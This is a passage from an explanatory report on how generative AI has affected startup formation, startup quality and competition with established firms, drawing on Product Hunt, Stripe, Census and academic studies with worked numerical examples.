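| Products counted | Teams' share before ChatGPT | Teams' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 of the day | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Top 30 | 38.1% | 39.5% |
| Top 50 | 34.4% | 33.9% |

Only the change in the top 10 is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it came mainly from teams of four or more. Solo founders still took nearly half of the top places. But teams made only about a fifth of launches before ChatGPT, so their products were far more likely than solo founders' to reach the top.

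The paper's text says that teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but its appendix shows a fall from 34.2 to 19.1 per cent. The smaller fall is more plausible, because the appendix comparison covers only about 22,400 of the roughly 53,000 launches before ChatGPT. The monthly counts for all launches imply a team share of about 21 per cent.

Product Hunt bases its ranking on votes, how quickly they arrive, and other activity such as comments. The ranking shows how an audience of developers, investors and technology enthusiasts reacts to a product on one day, not whether anyone pays for it or still uses it a year later. Large teams may do well partly because each member can ask friends to vote. The people listed with a product can include designers and engineers, so some "teams" are probably staff of an existing company.

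A ranking also has a fixed number of top places, however good the products are. New products took about 6,600 top-ten places in the 32 months before ChatGPT's release and 6,900 in the 32 months after, although launches roughly doubled. These figures would be much the same if every product had become twice as good. The study can therefore show that teams win more often, but not whether the number of good products changed.

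Kim, Kang and Song also conclude that much of the growth came from founders with little commitment, since 97 per cent of solo launches had no follow-up on Product Hunt within a year. But the share was already 95.1 per cent before ChatGPT. They estimate that the change amounts to about 215 additional launches a year, a very small number compared with the growth in launches. Many founders probably improve their products without announcing it on the site again.

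The amount a firm raises from investors is another imperfect measure of its quality. Companies with a single founder made up 30 per cent of the startups founded in 2024 but received 14.7 per cent of the cash raised in priced share sales that year, according to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025). This comparison exaggerates solo founders' disadvantage, because much of the cash went to companies founded earlier, when solo founders were less common. Some solo founders also choose not to seek investors.

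### Better survival in the Chicago study

*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship*, the Chicago dissertation, finds that in industries where AI can help founders more, firms created after ChatGPT's release were more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted more educated workers. It concludes that cheaper experiments help high-ability entrepreneurs most, so both the number and quality of new firms rise. Its abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

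The two studies seem to disagree about quality, but they measure different things.

| | Product Hunt study | Chicago dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as entry | The launch of a digital product | The creation of a firm |
| Groups compared | Solo founders and teams | Industries where AI can help founders more or less |
| Measure of quality | Rank among the day's launches | Survival, growth and workers' education |
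| Ideas left out | Those that nobody launched | Those that founders dropped before creating a firm |

The last row could explain much of the contrast. Suppose that before AI, 100 people founded firms and 60 of the firms lasted two years. With AI, 200 people launch a prototype. After seeing how customers react, 90 give up and 110 found firms, of which 77 last two years. A study of launches would show twice as much activity, most of it short-lived, while a study of firms would show 10 per cent more firms and a two-year survival rate of 70 per cent instead of 60.

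Each of the Chicago results could also have a less favourable explanation. Firms may survive longer because they cost less to keep open. They may seem to grow faster because they start smaller. Hiring one more person is 100 per cent growth for a firm with one employee, but only 25 per cent for a firm with four.

The workers' average education could rise because firms hire fewer junior staff. The AI-native firms in Kim and Koning's study had fewer entry-level workers and hired more people from elite universities, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. A startup of three experienced engineers has a better-educated staff, on average, than one that also employs two office assistants, but its product may not be better.

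Researchers could settle much of this by following the same products from launch to incorporation and then to sales. Until they do, the Chicago results are better evidence about firms, while the Product Hunt results are better evidence about early attempts. Neither set of results supports the view that AI has filled the economy with worse firms. Gupta and colleagues found higher productivity at startups more exposed to AI, but those startups were founded before ChatGPT was released.

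### Revenue on Stripe

Payment records show whether customers buy something. The payments company Stripe has published two sets of revenue figures for companies set up through Atlas, its service for founding US companies. The figures appear in *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* (Carey, 2025) and *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026).

| Revenue in the first six months, 2025 compared with 2024 | All Atlas startups | Solo founders |
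|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | +18% | – |
| Median | +39% | −23% |
| 90th percentile or top tenth | +52% | +19% |

The medians are hard to reconcile. Solo founders accounted for 63 per cent of the corporations set up through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. If they were also a majority in 2025, the median for teams must have risen steeply to offset the fall in the solo founders' median. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, because companies founded in the second half of 2025 did not yet have six months of sales when the first report appeared. The medians probably also exclude companies without any sales. Only 20 per cent of Atlas startups charged a customer within 30 days, and if most still had no sales after six months, the median for all startups would be zero.

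Both reports show a widening gap between typical and successful startups. In their first six months, the top tenth of solo founders earned about 34 times as much as the median solo founder in 2021 and 61 times as much in 2025. One would expect this if AI both allowed weaker ventures to start and helped the best ones.

Stripe's figures also somewhat support the finding that teams do better than solo founders among the most successful startups. Among startups founded in 2022 and 2023, those with one founder earned more at first, but after two years the top tenth of startups with several founders earned 53 per cent more than the top tenth of solo ones. Carey reports that investor funding does not explain the difference. But among the top 1 per cent of startups without outside investors, the difference was only 5 per cent. A few people can evidently do very well alone, even though most of these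 startups' first two years came before coding agents were widely used.

The number of fast-growing businesses has probably risen as well. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) reports that businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30 per cent more likely to reach $1 million in revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023. More businesses joined in 2025 than ever before, so the higher share also means a higher number. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, wrote in *Atlas Year* (2025) that both quantity and "some kind of quality" were increasing.

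Stripe has an interest in presenting its customers as successful, and there are other good reasons to treat its figures with caution. An established business can join Stripe, so its first year there may not be its first year of trading. From January 2025, Atlas also let founders accept payments before they had a tax number, which brought some sales forward. The figures also measure revenue rather than profit, and the difference can be large for a startup with high model fees.

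Official figures on successful one-person firms are hard to compare over time because the Census Bureau changed how it counts them. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, the Bureau used to assume that any business above a certain revenue had employees, and classified it as an employer even if the owner worked alone. The Bureau raised these revenue thresholds in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and its count of high-earning businesses without employees jumped. A researcher who compared the years before and after could easily mistake this jump for an effect of AI.

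### How much of the additional entry is innovative

Whether the new firms are innovative depends on what counts as innovation. A bookkeeper who works alone and uses AI agents to serve 200 clients is using a new method, even if her clients buy the same service as before. If innovation means offering customers something new, most of the additional firms are probably not innovative. Retail had the largest increase in the Chinese study and accounted for most of the growth in US business applications in 2025.

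Bena and colleagues found that the increase in new American firms came entirely from firms that started with fewer employees than was usual in their industry, while the number of larger new firms did not change. Starting small is a weaker sign of low ambition than it once was, because founders with new products now need fewer employees too.

The share of AI-native startups is more promising. It was 42.8 per cent among the recent startups that Bena and colleagues could classify, but they could classify only about 8 per cent of their database. If coverage was similar for recent startups and none of the others sold AI, the share would be between 3 and 4 per cent. The true share must lie between that and 42.8 per cent. The share also counts some products that are close copies of one another, such as tools for summarising meetings, because a copy depends on AI as much as the original does.

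Customers seem to want many of these products. Carey found that after two years, solo startups with AI-native products had almost twice the revenue of other solo startups. The advantage lay between roughly the middle and the 95th percentile of revenue. Revenue at the 99th percentile was nearly the same in both groups, so a few very successful firms do not explain the difference. However, founders who chose AI may have been more skilled, or may have benefited from temporary enthusiasm for anything that used it.

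The Product Hunt study roughly measures a product's novelty by counting how many other products launched on the same day had the same combination of descriptive tags. After ChatGPT's release, solo founders' products became about 4 per cent more distinctive relative to those of teams. This appears to conflict with the finding by Terwiesch and colleagues that GPT-4's product ideas are unusually alike. But tags describe products only crudely. An unusual combination, such as "fitness" and "accounting", doesn't make a product useful, and two apps with different tags may do nearly the same thing.

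Patents would be a stricter test because an examiner has to judge whether an invention is new, but they are slow to appear. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing, so if a firm founded in early 2025 first filed a year later, its application would become public only in the second half of 2027.

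## Competition between new and established firms

New firms often have to win customers from established ones, which can buy the same AI tools. Which side gains more from those tools depends on what each already owns and how much of its existing business each would have to change.

### What established firms own and what they have to protect

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece argued that inventors often lose out to firms with complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from an invention, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. One of his examples is the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals that bought scanners also needed training and maintenance, which established equipment makers such as General Electric could provide, and EMI left the business within about eight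 years.

A software incumbent has similar advantages over a startup. Its customers may find it inconvenient to leave, and it has years of data on what they do. It can survive a bad year, and it has lawyers who can answer a bank's questions about data protection. It can also spread the cost of adopting AI over more customers, but the cost of reorganising existing departments can outweigh this advantage. Suppose AI saves $4 a year per customer on support, and an incumbent with 50,000 customers must first spend $60,000 reorganising its support department. In the first year it gains $140,000, or $2.80 per customer. A startup with 1,000 customers and no department to reorganise might spend $500 setting up the same system. It would gain only $3,500, but that is $3.50 per customer, so its cost per customer would fall by more than the incumbent's.

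Incumbents may also hesitate to compete with their own products, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. Suppose a translation agency earns $600,000 a year from human translation and could launch an AI service that would earn $700,000 but take all its existing customers. The agency would gain only $100,000 a year, while a founder with no existing profit to replace would gain the full $700,000. But once a founder has launched such a service, the agency will lose its old profit anyway, so it has good reason to launch its own, and it already knows the customers.

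Generative AI lets new and established firms quickly copy each other's new features. Any technological lead then disappears, and customers choose on price, reputation or convenience. This probably favours established firms in markets where trust matters, such as accounting software, but has less effect where customers switch easily.

### AI use by firm size

Large firms in the United States are more likely than small ones to report using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys for the Federal Reserve. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms every two weeks whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to cover any business function, including marketing and accounts. About 10 per cent of firms answered yes under the old wording and 18 per cent under the new one at the end of 2025, so most of the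 jump between the two series reflects the change in the question.

AI use was also more strongly linked to firm size under the new question. In the results published in October 2026, which Willison charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), AI use was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent among those with 20 to 49. Among firms with four or fewer employees, it was below 20 per cent in May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over the preceding months, use had grown among firms with 20 or more employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones.

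The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives produced a much higher figure. In November 2025, an estimated 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, and 54 per cent at firms that used large language models. Most of the difference comes from counting workers instead of firms. Suppose 99 firms have 5 employees each and one has 505. If the large firm and 17 small ones use AI, then 18 per cent of firms use it, but they employ 59 per cent of the workers.

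Allen warns that adoption rates do not show whether large firms gain more from AI, because a firm with many employees is more likely to have some use to report. If every worker had an independent 5 per cent chance of using AI, a firm of 4 would have a 19 per cent chance of having at least one user, and a firm of 50 a 92 per cent chance. The real gap is much narrower, perhaps because managers ignore trivial uses. Many adopters also use AI in only part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a more detailed Census survey, found that 57 per cent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

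Age may matter separately from size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found higher AI use at younger firms, although nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Allen notes that the Atlanta Fed found similar use of language models among all but the largest firms. The Census survey leaves out businesses without employees, so it does not count solo founders who rely on AI.

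### Why old factories lost more from adopting AI

The drawbacks of adopting AI are easiest to see in manufacturing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied about 28,500 US factories in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Industrial AI then meant systems such as cameras that detect defects. Factories with one standard deviation more AI use were 1.3 per cent less productive than otherwise similar ones.

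The researchers also estimated that productivity fell by about 44 per cent at factories that adopted AI only because they had the expertise. These factories made up roughly 3 per cent of the sample and were less likely than average to have digitised much of their information, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effect on a typical adopter. The corresponding loss of profit, $11 million, would wipe out the average factory's profit, which is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

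Firms that persisted tended to recover. Among about 55,000 manufacturers, those with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had 0.8 per cent more employment growth by 2021, while the sector shrank by 1.5 per cent. But these results cover only surviving firms, and some adopters may have closed because of the early losses.

Younger firms did better with AI. The study's equation for 2012 to 2017 implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised productivity by about 3 per cent at a five-year-old firm, had no effect at a 13-year-old one, and reduced it by 4 per cent at a 50-year-old one. Old factories that adopted AI tended to abandon useful management routines, such as having workers review production figures. A machine operator who used to report a recurring fault at a weekly review may then have nowhere to report it, even if the new software cannot detect it.

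McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the old factories' productivity loss to these abandoned routines, by comparing a 32 per cent loss with a total of 68 per cent. But percentage losses compound, so a factory that has lost 32 per cent of its productivity must lose 53 per cent of what remains to end up 68 per cent down. On a proportional scale, the routines therefore account for only about a third of the fall.

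Large firms had an important advantage because they could apply the lessons of a costly trial at one factory to their others. The researchers estimated that when a firm used AI at some of its factories, output per worker at its other factories rose by about 40 per cent. A startup with a single plant has no other plants across which to spread the cost of its mistakes.

These findings give only limited guidance on generative AI. The comparison over time covers only firms that existed in both 2012 and 2017, so it leaves out startups designed around AI from the beginning. A chatbot subscription also disrupts a firm much less than a new production line. The manufacturing evidence is most relevant to firms that reorganise their work around AI, which is also where the startup founders surveyed by Colaiacovo and Koning reported the largest savings.

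### How earlier AI helped large firms grow

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, found that AI helped larger firms more. They used employees' résumés to measure how many AI specialists US listed companies had in 2010 and 2018. The table shows how much more companies grew over those years for each additional standard deviation of increase in their share of AI specialists. It groups companies outside the technology sector by their initial size within their sector.

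| Initial size | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | No effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Middle third | About +18% | About +16% | About +17% |
| Largest third | About +20% | About +18% | About +24% |

Even the smallest third were listed companies, so the table does not compare startups with incumbents. The middle third gained nearly as much as the largest third, which suggests that a firm needed a certain size to benefit but did not have to dominate its industry.

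Faster-growing companies might simply have been able to hire more AI specialists. To address this, Babina and colleagues compared companies that had long recruited from universities strong in AI research with companies that had not, and again found that AI investment raised growth. Companies that invested in AI grew mainly by creating products. They registered about 13 per cent more trademarks and 23 per cent more product patents, but their productivity did not improve. The researchers think large companies benefited most because they had more data. A biotechnology company with a large private collection of molecules, for example, can train a better model than a newcomer can.

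Concentration also rose in industries that invested more in AI. The largest listed firm's share of listed firms' sales in its industry grew by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI investment. The lower estimate, which accounts for more differences between industries, is only weakly significant. Concentration also rose in census data that include private firms. Babina and colleagues caution that AI may not have caused these industry changes. They also found no change in AI-investing firms' markups, so there is no sign that these firms used their larger size to raise prices relative to costs.

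Generative AI changes some of the conditions behind these results. A founder can now rent a model that another company has trained, whereas a company in 2015 usually needed its own specialists and data. *AI as "Co-founder"* argues from its Chinese data that the technology may therefore be a "pro-competitive force" that reduces concentration. Its evidence is that registrations shifted from large firms to small ones, but the large firms were also new, so the result does not show whether incumbents lost sales.

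### Why more firms can mean more concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, and one with 100 equal firms scores 100. In the made-up market below, 50 new firms enter and each win 0.2 per cent of sales.

| | Before | New firms take sales from the leader | New firms replace small firms, and the leader grows |
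|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Three medium firms | 15% each | 15% each | 15% each |
| Fifteen small firms | 1% each | 1% each | Closed |
| Fifty new firms | – | 0.2% each | 0.2% each |
| Number of firms | 19 | 69 | 54 |
| Index | 2,290 | 1,592 | 2,702 |

The number of firms rises in both cases, but concentration falls in one and rises in the other. The new firms themselves add only 2 points to the concentration index. Nearly all of the change depends on which firms lose customers to them and what happens to the leading firm, and counts of new firms do not measure either.

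AI helps people who sell through online platforms set up websites and answer customers, the economist John Haltiwanger said in an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). If thousands more people sell phone cases through Amazon or TikTok Shop, the market for phone cases becomes more crowded. But the platforms collect fees from all of these sellers, so the market for online sales platforms may become more concentrated.

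### Early evidence on exit, prices and acquisitions

Since 2022, most direct evidence on competition has come from individual markets and companies. *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a 2025 working paper by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam, is among the most informative studies. It examines an online marketplace for images that began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of images on sale grew sharply, which gave buyers more choice, but the number of sellers who did not use AI fell, evidently because some established sellers left. The marketplace remained and had more to sell, so generative AI could displace existing sellers without threatening the company that connected them to buyers.

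The evidence on translation is more about jobs than firms. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in 2025 that translators' employment had grown more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. Most of their data predate generative AI, and large agencies might have gained business while freelancers lost it.

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, shows how quickly an incumbent can decline. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 per cent of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google. Students could get similar help directly from a chatbot, so some of Chegg's business probably went to the large companies that supply AI models. This kind of replacement creates few opportunities for small entrants.

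A startup can succeed in a growing market while an incumbent's product also grows. Cursor grew quickly while Microsoft's rival product, GitHub Copilot, also gained users. Incumbents also buy startups, as when the website builder Wix bought Base44 in June 2025 for about $80 million. Base44, which lets people create software by describing it, was about six months old and had a single owner and only a few employees. Its founder had shown that one person could build a valuable product, but Wix could offer it to millions of existing customers.

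Counts of acquisitions exclude some deals that give an established firm much of what a buyer would want without owning the startup. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Days later, Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf.

These cases do not show how often incumbents win. Broad data on closures are not yet much help either, because the data Marchesi and Tang used end less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

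### How AI could change the size of firms

Competition between new and established firms may also change because firms stop doing some kinds of work themselves. A company tends to keep work in-house when finding, instructing and supervising an outside supplier would cost more. A clothing company, for instance, might employ its own designers because outside designers would take months to learn its style and might reveal its plans to rivals.

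In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs ask how such decisions would change if anyone could use AI that surpassed people in most intellectual work. They propose research questions and present no new data. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, but OpenAI did not support the work.

Competitors might be able to use AI to work out a company's methods from its products. A clothing company would then gain little secrecy by keeping its designers in-house, and might buy designs from a small specialist instead. Cheaper contracting would also help such specialists. But AI can also make it easier to coordinate departments, so a large company might manage more activities. Theory alone does not show which effect would be stronger.

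Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a chain of connected steps. An incumbent with a long chain may gain little from speeding up one step if the next cannot keep up, and the staff who could redesign the whole process are often busy running the current one. A startup can design its process around AI from the beginning. However, large firms may have better access to computing power and closer relationships with model suppliers. A startup's efficient design also won't protect it for long if others can copy it with the same AI.

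Profits could fall at firms of any size if a few powerful model suppliers raised their fees while customers used AI agents to search for lower prices. Cheaper production would then benefit suppliers and customers more than startups or incumbents.

### Replacement, coexistence or purchase

Each possible result of this competition would affect business dynamism differently.

| Result | New firms | Established firms | Likely effect on concentration |
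|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Some grow large and hire | Shrink or close | Falls at first, but could rise again if one newcomer dominates |
| Coexistence | Many start, but few grow | Keep most of their customers | Little change |
| Purchase | The most promising join larger firms | Grow by buying products and staff | Rises or stays high |

Dynamism would increase most if new firms replaced established ones, because workers and customers would move between firms. Such replacement can raise output even if total employment hardly changes, as probably happened after the French reform that Hombert and colleagues studied. Workers who lose their jobs may still do badly, especially if the new firms need fewer staff or different skills.

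Coexistence would raise the number of firms while leaving most jobs where they are. A town might gain 200 one-person consultancies without change at its main employers. The US evidence so far fits coexistence best. Bena and colleagues found job gains at new firms in exposed industries and no significant change at older ones, although a small percentage loss at older firms could still outweigh those gains.

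The prospect of being acquired could encourage people to start firms, because founders and investors may be paid long before a product makes a profit. Acquisition also brings products to more customers, as with Base44. But an incumbent may buy a startup to prevent competition. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their pharmaceutical data had this purpose. They could follow drug projects after a sale because databases track each project's development. Software companies seldom announce when they stop working on a product they have bought, so the same practice would be harder to detect among AI startups.
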